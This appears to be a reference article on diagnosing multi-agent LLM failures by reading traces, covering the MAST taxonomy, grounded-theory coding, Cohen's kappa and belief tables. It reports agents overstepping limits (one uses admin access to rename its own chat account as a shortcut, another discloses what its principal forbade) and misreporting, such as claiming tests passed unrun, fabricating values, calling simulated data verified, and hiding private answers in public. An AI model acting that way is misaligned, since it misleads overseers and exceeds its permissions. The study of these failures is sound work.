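# Diagnosing failures in multi-agent LLM systems by reading their traces

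## What a multi-agent trace records and what a final score leaves out

A multi-agent LLM system is software in which several large language models (LLMs), each with its own role and instructions, exchange messages or share the work on one task. Developers build these systems to write programs, research questions on the web, handle customer records and negotiate contracts. The first evidence that a run has failed is usually the score on its final output, such as a failed program test or an answer marked wrong. To learn how the failure happened, analysts read the trace, which is the full record of the run's messages, tool calls and tool results in order. Their methods come partly from software debugging and partly from the social sciences, where researchers have long used written rules to label interviews and field notes.

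A trace and a final score can give very different information about the same failure. In AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, a supervisor agent does chores by directing other agents, each in charge of one app. In one run, the supervisor needed the phone app, but no agent managed to log in, and the task scored zero.

In the trace of the same run, the supervisor sends the phone agent an email address and a password and tells it to log in. The phone agent prints the app's documentation, which says the username is the account's phone number. It still calls the login function with the email address, and the app returns "Invalid credentials". The phone agent reports that the credentials are wrong and asks for the correct username and password, but doesn't mention that the username should be a phone number. The supervisor doesn't ask what kind of username the app expects, and further logins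 fail in the same way. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, recorded the run while building MAST, a taxonomy of the ways multi-agent systems fail. *SHIELDA* (2025), a catalogue of things that go wrong in agent workflows, classifies the case as missing information and partly blames the supervisor for not requesting clarification.

Nobody could work this out from the zero, which leaves at least these questions open:

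- Who knew what? The phone agent had the rule about usernames in its input. The supervisor, which chose the credentials, never received it.
- When could the run still have been saved? Probably as late as the phone agent's report, since one more clause there would have given the supervisor what it lacked. Only a rerun with the clause added could confirm that.
- What should have caught the error? The one check visible in the exchange was the app's own login, and "Invalid credentials" fits a mistyped password just as well as a username of the wrong kind.

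A phone app that was simply out of service would have produced the same zero and called for a quite different repair.

### Agents and the ways developers combine them

An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and usually some tools. It receives an input, produces a message or a request to use a tool, receives the result and acts again. A tool can be anything the surrounding software can run, such as a web search, a file editor or the login function above.

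The model only produces text. Ordinary software called the harness does everything else, including building the model's inputs, running its tools and ending the run. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses for programming. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" evaluates the harness and model together. If the harness drops a message or cuts a document short, the model's next move may look foolish to a reader who doesn't know what the model received.

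Two roles are common. An orchestrator, such as the supervisor in the phone run, assigns work to the other agents and decides when the task is finished. A verifier checks another agent's work, and can be an agent, a test suite or a validation tool.

In the most common arrangement, an orchestrator directs a set of specialist agents. Information from one specialist reaches the others mainly through the orchestrator, so anything a specialist leaves out of its report never reaches the rest of the team, which is how the username rule was lost.

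Other systems run a fixed chain of roles, where each agent passes its output to the next. Anthropic built one for programming sessions that last several hours, with a planner, a generator that writes the code and an evaluator. If an early agent misreads the task, the next one can receive the misreading as an instruction, and the evaluator may be the first agent with reason to question it.

Agents in a debate need not divide the work. They can all answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own over several rounds until the group settles on a result. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 7,300 such tasks, including medical, financial and programming problems, and 3,543 of them ended in a wrong answer. Debate is meant to let agents correct each other, but a correct minority can also give way to a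 confident majority.

The most recent arrangement places peer agents in separate workspaces. For *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 2,500 runs in which every agent had its own container, a sealed-off computing environment with private documents, tools and passwords. Each agent also represented its own principal, a person or organisation, so a buyer's agent might face a seller's agent with opposed interests. The agents could find each other in a directory and send messages, but none could open another's files. An agent told "I have no access to that document" therefore could not directly check whether that was true.

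Real systems mix these forms. Pitre and colleagues, for instance, also tested debates with a hierarchy among the agents.

### What one step contains

A trace consists of steps, each recording one action by one agent. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) give an unusually explicit format for these steps. They assume that exactly one component of the system acts at a time. At step *t*, the acting component *a(t)* receives an input *x* and produces an output *y*. The trace stores the step number, the agent's identity, the input and the output. The researchers collected the traces by placing a software layer between the agents and the model that copied every request and response without changing the agents' code.

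The phone agent's failed login, set out in that format, looks like this:

| Part of the step | What it holds | In the phone run |
|---|---|---|
| Step number and agent | The position in the run and the agent that acted | Third step of the exchange, phone agent |
| Input | Everything the model received before acting: task, earlier messages, context the harness added | The supervisor's email address and password; the app's documentation with the username rule |
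| Output | The text the model produced | A line of code that calls the login function |
| Tool call and result | The tool's name, its arguments, what came back, and whether the call succeeded | Login with the email address as username; "Invalid credentials" |

Chen and colleagues also store information about the whole run: the task instruction, the list of agents with their prompts and tools, and the system's code and design documents. Without these, a reader may not know that an agent was supposed to check a certain fact.

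Many traces record much less. Who&When, an earlier collection of 184 failed runs, includes the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues judged that in at least 21% of those cases, a developer could not reliably tell which agent and which step had caused the failure. For example, if the phone run's trace left out the documentation, it would show only that the supervisor supplied credentials and the phone agent correctly reported their rejection, so a reader would blame the supervisor for a bad password.

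The same team measured the effect of leaving out the inputs on its own collection of 220 failures. An automated reader named the right step in 30% of cases when it had the complete trace and in 19% when the inputs were missing. Both figures are low, which suggests the task is hard, but removing the inputs still cut the number of correct answers by about a third.

A complete trace shows that the username rule was in the phone agent's input and that the agent then acted against it. Even so, it doesn't show how the model interpreted the rule internally, so in this reference a "belief" means only a proposition that an agent asserts or acts on. When agents work in separate containers, the messages alone may not distinguish an honest mistake from a deliberate falsehood, so Shekkizhar and colleagues had to compare claims such as "I fetched it" with a record of what had happened inside the container.

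Traces are also very long. The Berkeley traces averaged over 15,000 lines each, so a reader who spent two seconds on every line would need more than eight hours to read one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, generates thousands of traces in its evaluations; AISI's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* puts each at the equivalent of dozens of pages. Transluce, which makes software for reading traces, reports that a single agent's trace can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, the word fragments that models process. Multiple agents add to the length because a message may appear once in the sender's output and again in the input of every agent that receives it. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, the abstract of a 2026 keynote at the machine-learning conference ICML, describes such records as too large for consistent expert review.

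### How an outcome score comes about

Most evaluations stop at the score. The system attempts a task with fixed inputs and a success criterion, and a grader marks the outcome. Anthropic distinguishes the outcome from what the agent says about it. A booking agent may say that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

A test suite is the natural grader for programming tasks. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, uses real problem reports from software projects, and a solution passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. Shekkizhar and colleagues graded their customer-service tasks on 30 criteria concerning the final state of a database. For legal documents, where no such check exists, they had a language model apply a rubric and report the share of criteria met. People can also grade, but at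 much greater cost. Where a task has several graders, the evaluator may require all of them to pass or set a threshold on a weighted total.

A model's output varies from one attempt to the next, so a single pass or fail means little, and evaluators usually repeat the task. They commonly report pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, or pass^k, the probability that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, pass@k is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and pass^k is *p*ᵏ. With *p* at 75% and three attempts, these are about 98% and 42%, so the same system can look nearly perfect or rather unreliable, depending on whether its user needs one good answer or needs every answer to be good.

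Scores of this kind let a developer compare two models on hundreds of tasks overnight, or notice that yesterday's change broke something that used to work. They don't depend on the steps an agent took, which is often an advantage. Anthropic advises developers to grade what an agent produced rather than the steps it took, because agents regularly find valid approaches that a test's designers did not foresee. For example, a rule that the phone agent must always read the documentation before logging in would penalise an agent that already had the right number.

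But a low score may also come from a faulty grader. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark that includes reproducing numerical results. A researcher then found, among other problems, that the grader was rejecting "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive harness, the score rose to 95%. As a rule, Anthropic doesn't trust a score until someone has read some of the traces behind it. Resource limits can also make a score misleading. As AISI notes, a single benchmark number doesn't show how much computation the evaluators allowed the agent, and an agent that reached its limit can look like one that lacked the skill.

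### What a passing score can hide

Traces are worth reading even when the final score is good, as a scenario from Shekkizhar and colleagues shows. A vendor's agent and a client's agent negotiated compensation for a service failure. Both filed the same settlement of $24,000, and it passed all ten outcome checks, which included whether each side had filed and whether the credit was within its limits. But during the negotiation, the vendor's agent had told the client what caused the failure, which its principal had forbidden it to disclose. It scored 4 out of 10 in a separate audit of its conduct.

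Final scores can also hide differences between models. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* warns that models with similar pass rates may differ in safety, since one may be more prone to take disruptive actions or misreport its progress.

A reasoning error in a failed trace does not by itself explain the failure, because successful runs can contain the same kind of error. Pitre and colleagues took 500 debates that had ended in the right answer and had a language model look for errors without telling it how the debates ended. It found at least one error in 91.2% of them, though that figure may be too high, since a model asked to look for errors may be too ready to find them. Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of the successful debates and 35% of the failed ones. Failures to recover from an error appeared in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones,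 but part of that difference is true by definition, since a debate that ends on a wrong answer has not recovered.

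## How readers turn traces into defined failure modes

A count such as "reasoning errors in 35% of failed debates" requires a shared definition of a reasoning error. Without shared definitions, one reader of the phone run might report a login problem and another a communication problem, and nobody could tell how often the same problem occurred in other runs. Analysts therefore code traces, which means attaching defined labels to passages. A failure mode is a label for a recurring way that runs go wrong. A codebook contains the written definitions and the rules for attaching the labels.

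Most of the procedure comes from grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in *The Discovery of Grounded Theory* (1967). Grounded theorists build their categories from what they find in interviews, field notes or other records, whereas a conventional study starts with a hypothesis and tests it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used the method to build MAST. Six experts read some 150 traces, each spending more than 20 hours. If they split the traces evenly, 20 hours would allow about 48 minutes per trace, or five lines a second at the average length, so they must have skimmed a good deal.

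### Reading without a list

The analysts first choose which traces to read, and they look for variety. Cemri and colleagues took more than 30 traces from each of five systems:

- ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies, with agents in roles such as engineer and reviewer.
- HyperAgent has a planner that directs separate agents for finding, editing and running code.
- AppWorld uses the supervisor and app agents of the phone run.
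- AG2 is a general toolkit for building agent teams, which here solved maths problems.

When a system's developers had reported results on a benchmark, the researchers took tasks from it, so the failures came from work the system was meant to do. They held back two more systems, Magentic-One and OpenManus, for a later test.

The next step is open coding, in which readers go through a trace and give short descriptive labels, called codes, to whatever seems relevant, without a preset list. In *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had language models do this on single-agent traces. Their format for a code is useful: two to five words for what happens, the steps where it happens, and a short quotation as evidence. They ask for codes that describe patterns of behavior rather than restate tool calls. In the phone run, "calls login function" would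 be too literal, since it also fits successful runs. "Omits the format rule" is better because it describes something that could recur in a team whose task involves no phone or login.

As the codes accumulate, readers compare each new one with those they already have, which grounded theorists call constant comparison. Suppose an agent in another trace learns that dates must have a certain format and doesn't pass this on. The readers must decide whether the code from the phone run covers this case, and they may widen it to "withholds information another agent needs". They also write memos explaining why they drew a line where they did. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), a study of agents that write research reports, keeps the codes in a running inventory for this purpose. Lu and colleagues also log every addition, merger and split, so that anyone who doubts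 a category can follow it back to the passages behind it.

Readers then link codes across traces, for example by cause or consequence, and group them. Cemri and colleagues grouped their codes into failure modes, and those modes into three categories.

They stopped at saturation, the point where further traces bring no new insights. Researchers usually decide by judgement when they have reached it. Lu and colleagues instead used a rule, stopping once the number of new categories had stayed below a set threshold for two rounds in a row. In their runs, the size of the codebook levelled off at a different value for each dataset. They concede that their rule doesn't fully capture what grounded theorists mean by saturation, which also concerns how well the examples fill out each category.

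Saturation holds only for the kind of trace in the sample. All five Berkeley systems had agents that shared a process, and Shekkizhar and colleagues found that three MAST modes (loss of conversation history, conversation reset and step repetition) do not arise in the same form when each agent keeps its own private context. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, compared MAST with their own list of 65 failure types. Of the 1,196 failures they had collected from GitHub, 63% belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. They also inspected 50 of the failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Much of this gap exists because their material also includes single agents, changed interfaces and broken infrastructure. MAST makes finer distinctions than their list does about coordination between agents.

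### Writing rules that other readers can follow

Li and colleagues turned their list of failure names into a codebook by giving each type a definition, examples and notes on how to distinguish it from similar types. They merged labels that referred to the same mechanism, and they split failures that looked alike but differed in cause, diagnostic signal or the repair they needed. For example, an agent may keep retrying a failed tool call. If it ignores the error message, the developer needs a retry limit or better recovery logic. If its request was valid but the outside service had changed, the developer needs to monitor that service. After every change to the codebook, the researchers rechecked the records they had already coded, so that one version covered the whole dataset.

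Readers also have to decide how many labels to give a run. Pitre and colleagues attach as many as the evidence supports, and choose each label by what the behaviour does in the run. An answer that drifts from round to round is a consensus failure if it makes the group's agreement unstable, and a recovery failure if it pulls the agents away from a correction they already had. *AgentRx* (2026), a method for diagnosing failed runs, allows exactly one label, at the step it treats as critical. Single labels are easier to count, but they force a choice when two descriptions are both true.

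MAST has no label for inefficiency because Cemri and colleagues deliberately removed it from the codebook to focus on whether tasks came out right. In one AppWorld trace, for example, the agents fetched ten songs from a playlist one at a time, over ten rounds of conversation, when a single request would have returned all ten. A developer worried about cost would need to add inefficiency back to the codebook.

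A finished codebook can also narrow what its readers notice. To test for this, Pitre and colleagues gave each of 200 failed debates to three annotators and asked them to describe what went wrong before seeing any labels. Of the errors they described, 93.4% fitted one of the codebook's detailed labels. The researchers did the matching themselves, so the figure may be somewhat high, but it is still better evidence of coverage than asking people to choose from a list. The annotators then labelled the same debates using the codebook, and their choices overlapped by 0.73 for the detailed labels and 0.82 for the broad ones. This overlap is the number of labels two annotators share divided by the number that either of them gave, and it is not corrected for chance agreement.

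### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Chance matters because most failure modes are absent from most traces. Two readers who hardly looked and nearly always answered "no" would agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two readers would match if each answered "yes" at the same overall rate as before, but independently of the other. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

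Suppose that two readers each make 100 yes/no decisions about whether a mode is present:

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| **Reader A: yes** | 10 | 3 |
| **Reader A: no** | 3 | 84 |

They agree on 94 of the 100. Each reader answers "yes" 13% of the time and "no" 87% of the time, so by chance they would both answer "yes" in 0.13 × 0.13 = 1.7% of cases and both answer "no" in 0.87 × 0.87 = 75.7%. Chance agreement is therefore about 77.4%, and kappa is (0.94 − 0.774) / (1 − 0.774), or about 0.73. The raw 94% makes their agreement look stronger than it is, because the readers covered only about three-quarters of the distance between chance and perfect agreement.

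When "yes" is rare, a few decisions can change kappa a lot. If each reader had changed a different one of their ten joint "yes" answers to "no", raw agreement would fall only to 92%, but kappa would drop to about 0.62. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which two graders agree on 90% of items but kappa is about 0.44. If both graders pass every item, they agree completely, but kappa is undefined because chance agreement is also 100% and the formula divides by zero.

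Cohen's kappa compares two readers. With three, researchers can average it over all pairs, as *AgentRx* does, or use Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for larger groups. There is no fixed threshold for a good score. Cemri and colleagues call scores above 0.8 strong and those above 0.9 "almost perfect", while *AgentRx* uses nearly the same phrase as the latter for all scores from 0.8 up.

### The three rounds behind MAST

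Cemri and colleagues used kappa, a measure of agreement between annotators, to guide the later work on MAST. In the first round, three annotators independently marked which modes in the draft codebook were present in each of the same five traces. Their average kappa was 0.24, so they were interpreting the definitions, which had emerged from more than 150 traces, differently. The annotators then discussed the five traces until they agreed about every mode in each one, rewording definitions and splitting, merging or dropping some modes as they went. Across all the rounds, Cemri and colleagues spent about ten hours on resolving disagreements alone.

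The second round used five new traces, each from a different system. This was sensible because the annotators would have remembered their decisions on the old traces. Kappa rose to 0.92, then was 0.84 on a third set of five traces.

The paper's main agreement figure is 0.88, reported for 15 traces. That is exactly the mean of 0.92 and 0.84, so it appears to leave out the first round and cover only ten traces. The people who labelled the traces had also rewritten the definitions together. Their agreement shows that readers can learn to apply the codebook consistently, but it doesn't show whether a newcomer with only the written definitions would do as well.

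The researchers also tried the codebook on Magentic-One and OpenManus, the two systems they had held back, and reached 0.79. This is better evidence that the modes apply to other systems, although the readers were again insiders. The released labels cover 19 traces in four rounds, and the codebook has 18 modes in the first round, 17 in the next two and 14 in the last. If the rounds are in order, the annotators reached 0.92 and 0.84 with 17 modes, and only the final round tested the 14 that the paper presents.

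Li and colleagues used a similar process on a larger sample. Kappa in their pilot was only about 0.3 to 0.4, mostly because of ambiguous boundary cases. In the final check, two people independently coded 150 GitHub failures and 80 records from the research literature, and kappa was between 0.61 and 0.79, depending on what they were coding. These scores are lower than MAST's, but the readers had many more types to choose from and far more cases they could disagree on.

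### The 14 modes and how often they appear

MAST groups its failure modes by where in the system the problem is thought to lie. The shares below come from the April 2025 version, which covers just over 200 traces.

| Category | Failure mode | What happens in the trace | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification issues (41.77%) | Disobey task specification | The agents break a requirement of the task | 10.98% |
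| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 0.50% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo work already done | 17.14% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Earlier context drops out | 3.33% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents carry on after they should have stopped | 9.82% |
| Inter-agent misalignment (36.94%) | Conversation reset | The exchange starts again without reason | 2.33% |
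| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent proceeds on a wrong assumption | 11.65% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts away from the task | 7.15% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something another needs | 1.66% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another told it | 0.17% |
| | Reasoning–action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.98% |
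| Task verification (21.30%) | Premature termination | The run ends before the task is complete | 7.82% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result, or not fully | 6.82% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check takes place but gets the answer wrong | 6.66% |

One run can show several modes, yet the 14 shares add up to 100%, so they are shares of all the labels given. The 17% for repeated steps is therefore not the percentage of runs that contained one, which a reader could find only by counting runs.

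After the agreement study, Cemri and colleagues had a language model label the remaining traces, so most of these labels come from the model and the shares reflect whatever it tends to miss or over-report. By the time *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* appeared at NeurIPS later in 2025, the dataset had grown to 1,642 traces, again labeled by a language model, and the first category had become "system design issues". The shares also differ between versions of the paper.

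The shares of each failure mode can differ a lot from one set to another. A diagram in the April version still shows an older set, in which incorrect verification is the second most common mode at 13.61%. In the newer set, it is ninth at 6.66%, while failing to ask for clarification has risen from 2.09% to 11.65%. A developer using the shares to decide what to repair first would have reached different conclusions within a few weeks, even if the underlying systems had not changed.

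The totals also depend on the mix of systems, since premature termination was especially common in AppWorld and step repetition in OpenManus. All the systems ran on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now well behind the state of the art. The percentages probably won't hold for newer models, though the definitions may well still apply.

### What happens when other readers use the labels

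A stricter test of a codebook is to have people who did not write it apply it. Luan, Yu and colleagues came close to this in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which condensed several MAST modes into four categories. Three annotators with software backgrounds practised on examples with known labels, then labelled 536 failed runs on web tasks. Fleiss' kappa for each run's main category was 0.62, which is respectable but well below the Berkeley study's 0.88. This isn't a straight repeat of that study, because the team merged and partly redefined the modes.

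Three of the four categories scored about 0.7 when the annotators judged only whether each was present. The fourth, repeated or stalled progress, scored 0.37, even though pairs of annotators agreed on it 79% of the time. That category combines step repetition with unawareness of termination conditions, which together account for 27% of the labels in the April version of MAST.

When an agent repeats a step, readers have to judge whether the repetition was justified. An agent that searches twice may be stuck, or it may be making a reasonable second attempt. Luan and colleagues count repetition as a failure only after the trace shows that the current plan cannot succeed. They don't count a single justified retry or a retry with new parameters. Readers can still disagree about when a plan became hopeless.

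A fourth annotator reviewed every case and could overrule the other three. The reviewer removed 16 labels that marked a broken task constraint, all of which the three had given independently. Either the three made the same mistake 16 times or the reviewer was wrong. Kappa cannot be used to tell which, because it measures only agreement between annotators.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026), which examines how agents coordinate on puzzles and planning tasks, also reports low agreement on a particular label. Four expert annotators reached a Fleiss' kappa of only 0.398 on whether agents had properly grounded what they told each other. An average for a whole codebook can hide low agreement on one label, so agreement is more useful when researchers report it for each mode.

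### One label can cover several causes

Even when all readers agree on a label, they may not know the cause. Cemri and colleagues note that information can go missing because one agent withheld it, another ignored it, the context grew too long, or the system managed the context badly. The phone run fits two failure modes: information withholding by the phone agent and failure to ask for clarification by the supervisor.

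When a system disobeys the task specification, the cause is harder to identify. Cemri and colleagues at Berkeley list four possible explanations: a badly designed system, a vague request from the user, a model that didn't understand the instruction, and a model that understood it but failed to follow it. In one case they examined, they asked ChatDev for a standard Wordle game with a daily five-letter word, and it wrote a program with a small fixed list of words. They then asked explicitly for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, but ChatDev still used a fixed list. A vague request is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for that program. The researchers conclude that ChatDev's design is at fault, but a model that failed to follow the instruction would have produced the same result.

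It is safer to read MAST's modes as symptoms that need not have separate causes, though its category names can obscure this. MAST classes step repetition as a specification issue because rigid rules about whose turn it is are taken to be the cause, but the trace shows only an agent doing the same thing again. Luan and colleagues describe their own MAST-derived categories more cautiously, as symptoms that a reader can observe in a trace and that need not correspond to separate causes.

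Researchers can test whether a suspected cause matters by changing it. Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev's roles. They rewrote the prompts that define the agents' jobs so that each agent would keep to its own role and respect the company's hierarchy, but kept the model and user requests the same. ChatDev completed 11 of 32 small programming tasks with the new prompts, up from 8. The paper reports this as a gain of 9.4%, which its appendix shows to be percentage points, from 25.0% to 34.4%.

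The researchers describe the gains from their interventions as statistically significant, but three extra tasks are weak evidence. If the unchanged system had a one-in-four chance on every task, its total would have a standard deviation of about 2.4 tasks across repeats, so luck could easily explain a difference of three. The rewrite also changed the tester's prompt, so any real gain may have come partly from better testing. Role violations made up only 0.5% of the labels across all systems, so they would have been near the bottom of any repair list based on the table.

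## Reconstructing what each agent knew and believed

A reader who labels the phone run "information withholding" assumes that the phone agent had the username rule and that the supervisor lacked it. Both assumptions are easy to check in an exchange of a few steps. In a trace with hundreds of steps, readers can lose track of when each agent learned something, and may blame an agent for ignoring information it had not yet received.

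A belief table guards against this. The reader starts from the wrong answer or failed action and works backwards to the propositions that would have had to be true for the agents' steps to make sense. Each proposition gets the same five entries:

| Entry | What the reader records | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The step at which the proposition became true or false | Tool results, files and databases, the task's reference answer |
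| Told | The step at which it entered each agent's input, and its source | Recorded inputs, including anything the harness added |
| Said | The steps at which each agent asserted or denied it | Messages, reports, the final answer |
| Acted on | The steps that make sense only if the agent took it to be true | Tool calls, delegated work, decisions to wait or stop |
| Contrary evidence | The step at which evidence against it reached each agent, and what the agent did next | Inputs, then the outputs that follow them |

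The truth entry needs step numbers because facts change during a run. "The tests pass" may be true at step 20 and false at step 25, after another agent edits a file. An agent that repeats the claim at step 30 is out of date, which is a different problem from making it up.

The "told" entry should trace a claim to its original source. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* that systems should record, as they run, what changed in an agent's beliefs, on what evidence, and how reliable the source was. Someone reading a trace can look for the same information afterwards. They also warn that several agents can repeat one claim until it looks like independent agreement. If three agents report the same delivery date and all of them got it from one web page, the table should show one source.

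### Being told, saying and acting

An agent can receive a fact and never use it. *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company where a language model plays the agent's colleagues, describes a task in which the agent asks who it should introduce itself to next. A colleague names Chen Xinyi from the frontend team, but the agent never contacts her and treats the task as finished. The table therefore has an entry under "told" but none under "acted on". The phone agent likewise never used the username rule.

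"Acted on" takes the most judgement, because the same behaviour can have several explanations. When the phone agent logs in with an email address, it acts as if the email address were the username. If it had tried an email address, a phone number and a full name in quick succession, guessing would be a more natural explanation. Readers should note the rival explanation next to the entry.

Once the entries are in place, they separate several kinds of mistake:

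- A false belief conflicts with the truth entry at the step where the agent asserts it or acts on it.
- An unsupported belief has nothing behind it in the agent's input. It may still be true, as when an agent reports that the tests pass without having run them, and they do.
- A mistaken belief about what another agent knows conflicts with that other agent's told entry. An orchestrator makes this mistake if it tells a specialist to "use the new deadline" and the specialist never received one. CooperBench, a benchmark for pairs of coding agents, counts such errors among its failures of expectation.

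These failures need different fixes. An agent that trusted a wrong document needs a better one, while an agent that invented a test result should be required to show the test's output. If the orchestrator left the deadline out of its message, it only needs to include it.

### The Alex Turner run

One released run from TheAgentCompany shows how a single false belief can use up most of a run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account. The agent's task was to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, over the company chat where a code repository was, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the chat as an administrator, used the user administration page to rename its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent its question to a different colleague, addressed the message to Alex, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns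 it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The run ended after 98 actions and 22 minutes, with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

The benchmark's developers tell what is probably the same story much more briefly, under the heading "Deceiving oneself". In their version, which doesn't name Alex Turner, the agent could not find the right person on the chat and gave "another user" that person's name as a shortcut. Wang and colleagues say the agent renamed itself. The difference affects the analysis, because renaming another user would have given the agent a false Alex to write to, while renaming itself still left it with nobody to ask.

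The table below follows the more detailed account:

| Entry | "Alex Turner has received the question" | "The agent still needs the repository's location" |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | False throughout | True throughout |
| Told | No source; the agent's only message went to another colleague | At the start, in the task |
| Said | Implied by every report that it is waiting for Alex's reply | Implied by the same reports |
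| Acted on | 81 turns of waiting | The question, then the waiting |
| Contrary evidence | Two observations showed it; the agent responded to neither | None reported |

The agent knew it still lacked the location and never claimed to have finished, but it wrongly believed that Alex had received the question. Nothing in the agent's input supported that belief, and it concerned what someone else knew, so a single belief can fit all the definitions above. A narrow fix would be to check the recipient's name after sending a message.

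The 81 reports of waiting are better counted as one persistent belief than as 81 separate confirmations. Each turn's input would normally include the earlier reports, so the model may simply have continued the pattern.

The renaming itself is harder to interpret because it fits more than one belief. Wang and colleagues treat it as the origin of the failure, because the agent chose to rename an account when it could have searched the directory. The agent may have expected the chat to deliver messages to any account with the right name, or an automatic check to look only for the name. "Deceiving oneself" is too strong a description for either belief, since neither shows that the agent later mistook the renamed account for the real Alex's.

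### Contrary evidence that nobody used

Unused evidence of this kind is common in failed runs. Wang and colleagues had a language model read 95 of them, nearly all from Who&When, and record where each error entered and whether anything in the trace contradicted it. In 68 runs, contrary evidence appeared before the failure became visible. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

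In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already present when the error first appeared, so readers need to search the steps before a mistaken claim as well as those after it.

The numbers warrant some caution because Wang and colleagues report no agreement figures between human readers, and most of their traces lack recorded inputs. Without those inputs, the model had to infer from the conversation much of what each agent had seen, and it is also hard to name the responsible step. The sample also contains only failures. A run in which an agent noticed the contrary evidence and recovered would probably have succeeded and been left out, so these figures don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

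The same records roughly show where wrong beliefs come from. In 25 runs, the first error was a fabrication, meaning that an agent asserted something it had never observed or passed a made-up value to a tool, such as the file path "path_to_local_copy". In 10 runs, an agent misread or dropped an observation it had received. In 40 runs, the largest group, the first error was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information. For those runs, a belief table can rule out missing information, but the reader still has to explain the decision.

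### What agents say in public and answer in private

In the table so far, an assertion counts as evidence of a belief. Two studies tested how reliable that evidence is by asking agents for their views where no other agent could see the answer.

Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Believed but Not Said*, set up chats in which ten agents, all running the same model, discussed one factual question for 16 rounds. In some chats, one or three of the agents were told to keep arguing for a particular false answer. The others were given a personality and told to talk naturally, but were not warned about these attackers. After every round, the researchers asked each ordinary agent the question in a separate call and kept the answer out of the chat. A language model then labelled the private answers and, separately, the public messages. The study covered six models and 143 questions.

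Without attackers, 0.6% of the ordinary agents finished with the false answer. One attacker raised this to 44.8%, and three raised it to 60.5%. Much of this change was not visible in the chat. With three attackers, ordinary agents gave the false answer in private on 51.6% of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but endorsed it in public on only 19.7%.

One question was where the painter Jan van de Cappelle was born. The correct answer was Amsterdam, but the attackers insisted on Orchies. An agent named Grace privately answered Orchies both before and after the second round, but in the chat she only remarked on the discrepancy and asked what might explain it. Someone reading only the public messages would have thought she was undecided.

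Across all turns with a false private answer, 34.3% of the public messages endorsed the claim, 36.6% ignored it, 21.2% hedged and 7.4% rejected it. A reader who has only the chat must reason in the other direction, from the message to the likely private answer. These averages allow a rough calculation:

- Among messages that endorsed the claim, about 0.516 × 0.343 / 0.197, or 90%, came from agents with the false private answer.
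- Among all the other messages, about 0.516 × 0.657 / 0.803, or 42%, did too.

In these chats, open agreement was a fairly reliable sign of a false answer, but its absence was weak evidence either way. Both percentages depend on how common the false answer was. Hardly any agent held it in the chats without attackers, so a hedge there would have been almost no evidence of a false answer.

Timing could explain some of the gap between agents' private answers and their public messages, since an agent might speak, hear the attackers afterwards and only then change its answer. Huang and colleagues therefore looked at agents that gave the false answer both before and after a round, and these agents still hedged on the claim or ignored it in 57.6% of their messages. Agents in a loose chat may also seldom state any answer, but that explains part of the gap at most, since agents with the true answer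 rejected the false claim in 61.9% of their turns. The labels are another source of error. A second model agreed with 87.5% of the private labels, but Huang and colleagues warn that public endorsement is harder to recognise and that their figure for it may be too low.

Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, found a gap in the opposite direction. They had pairs of agents debate for five rounds whether to promote an employee, endorse a bill or submit a manuscript. At each turn, the agent gave one public answer and one private answer, which the prompt described as confidential and the other agent never saw. The prompts gave no instruction to win, persuade or agree, but some gave one agent a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a past favour or a future need for support.

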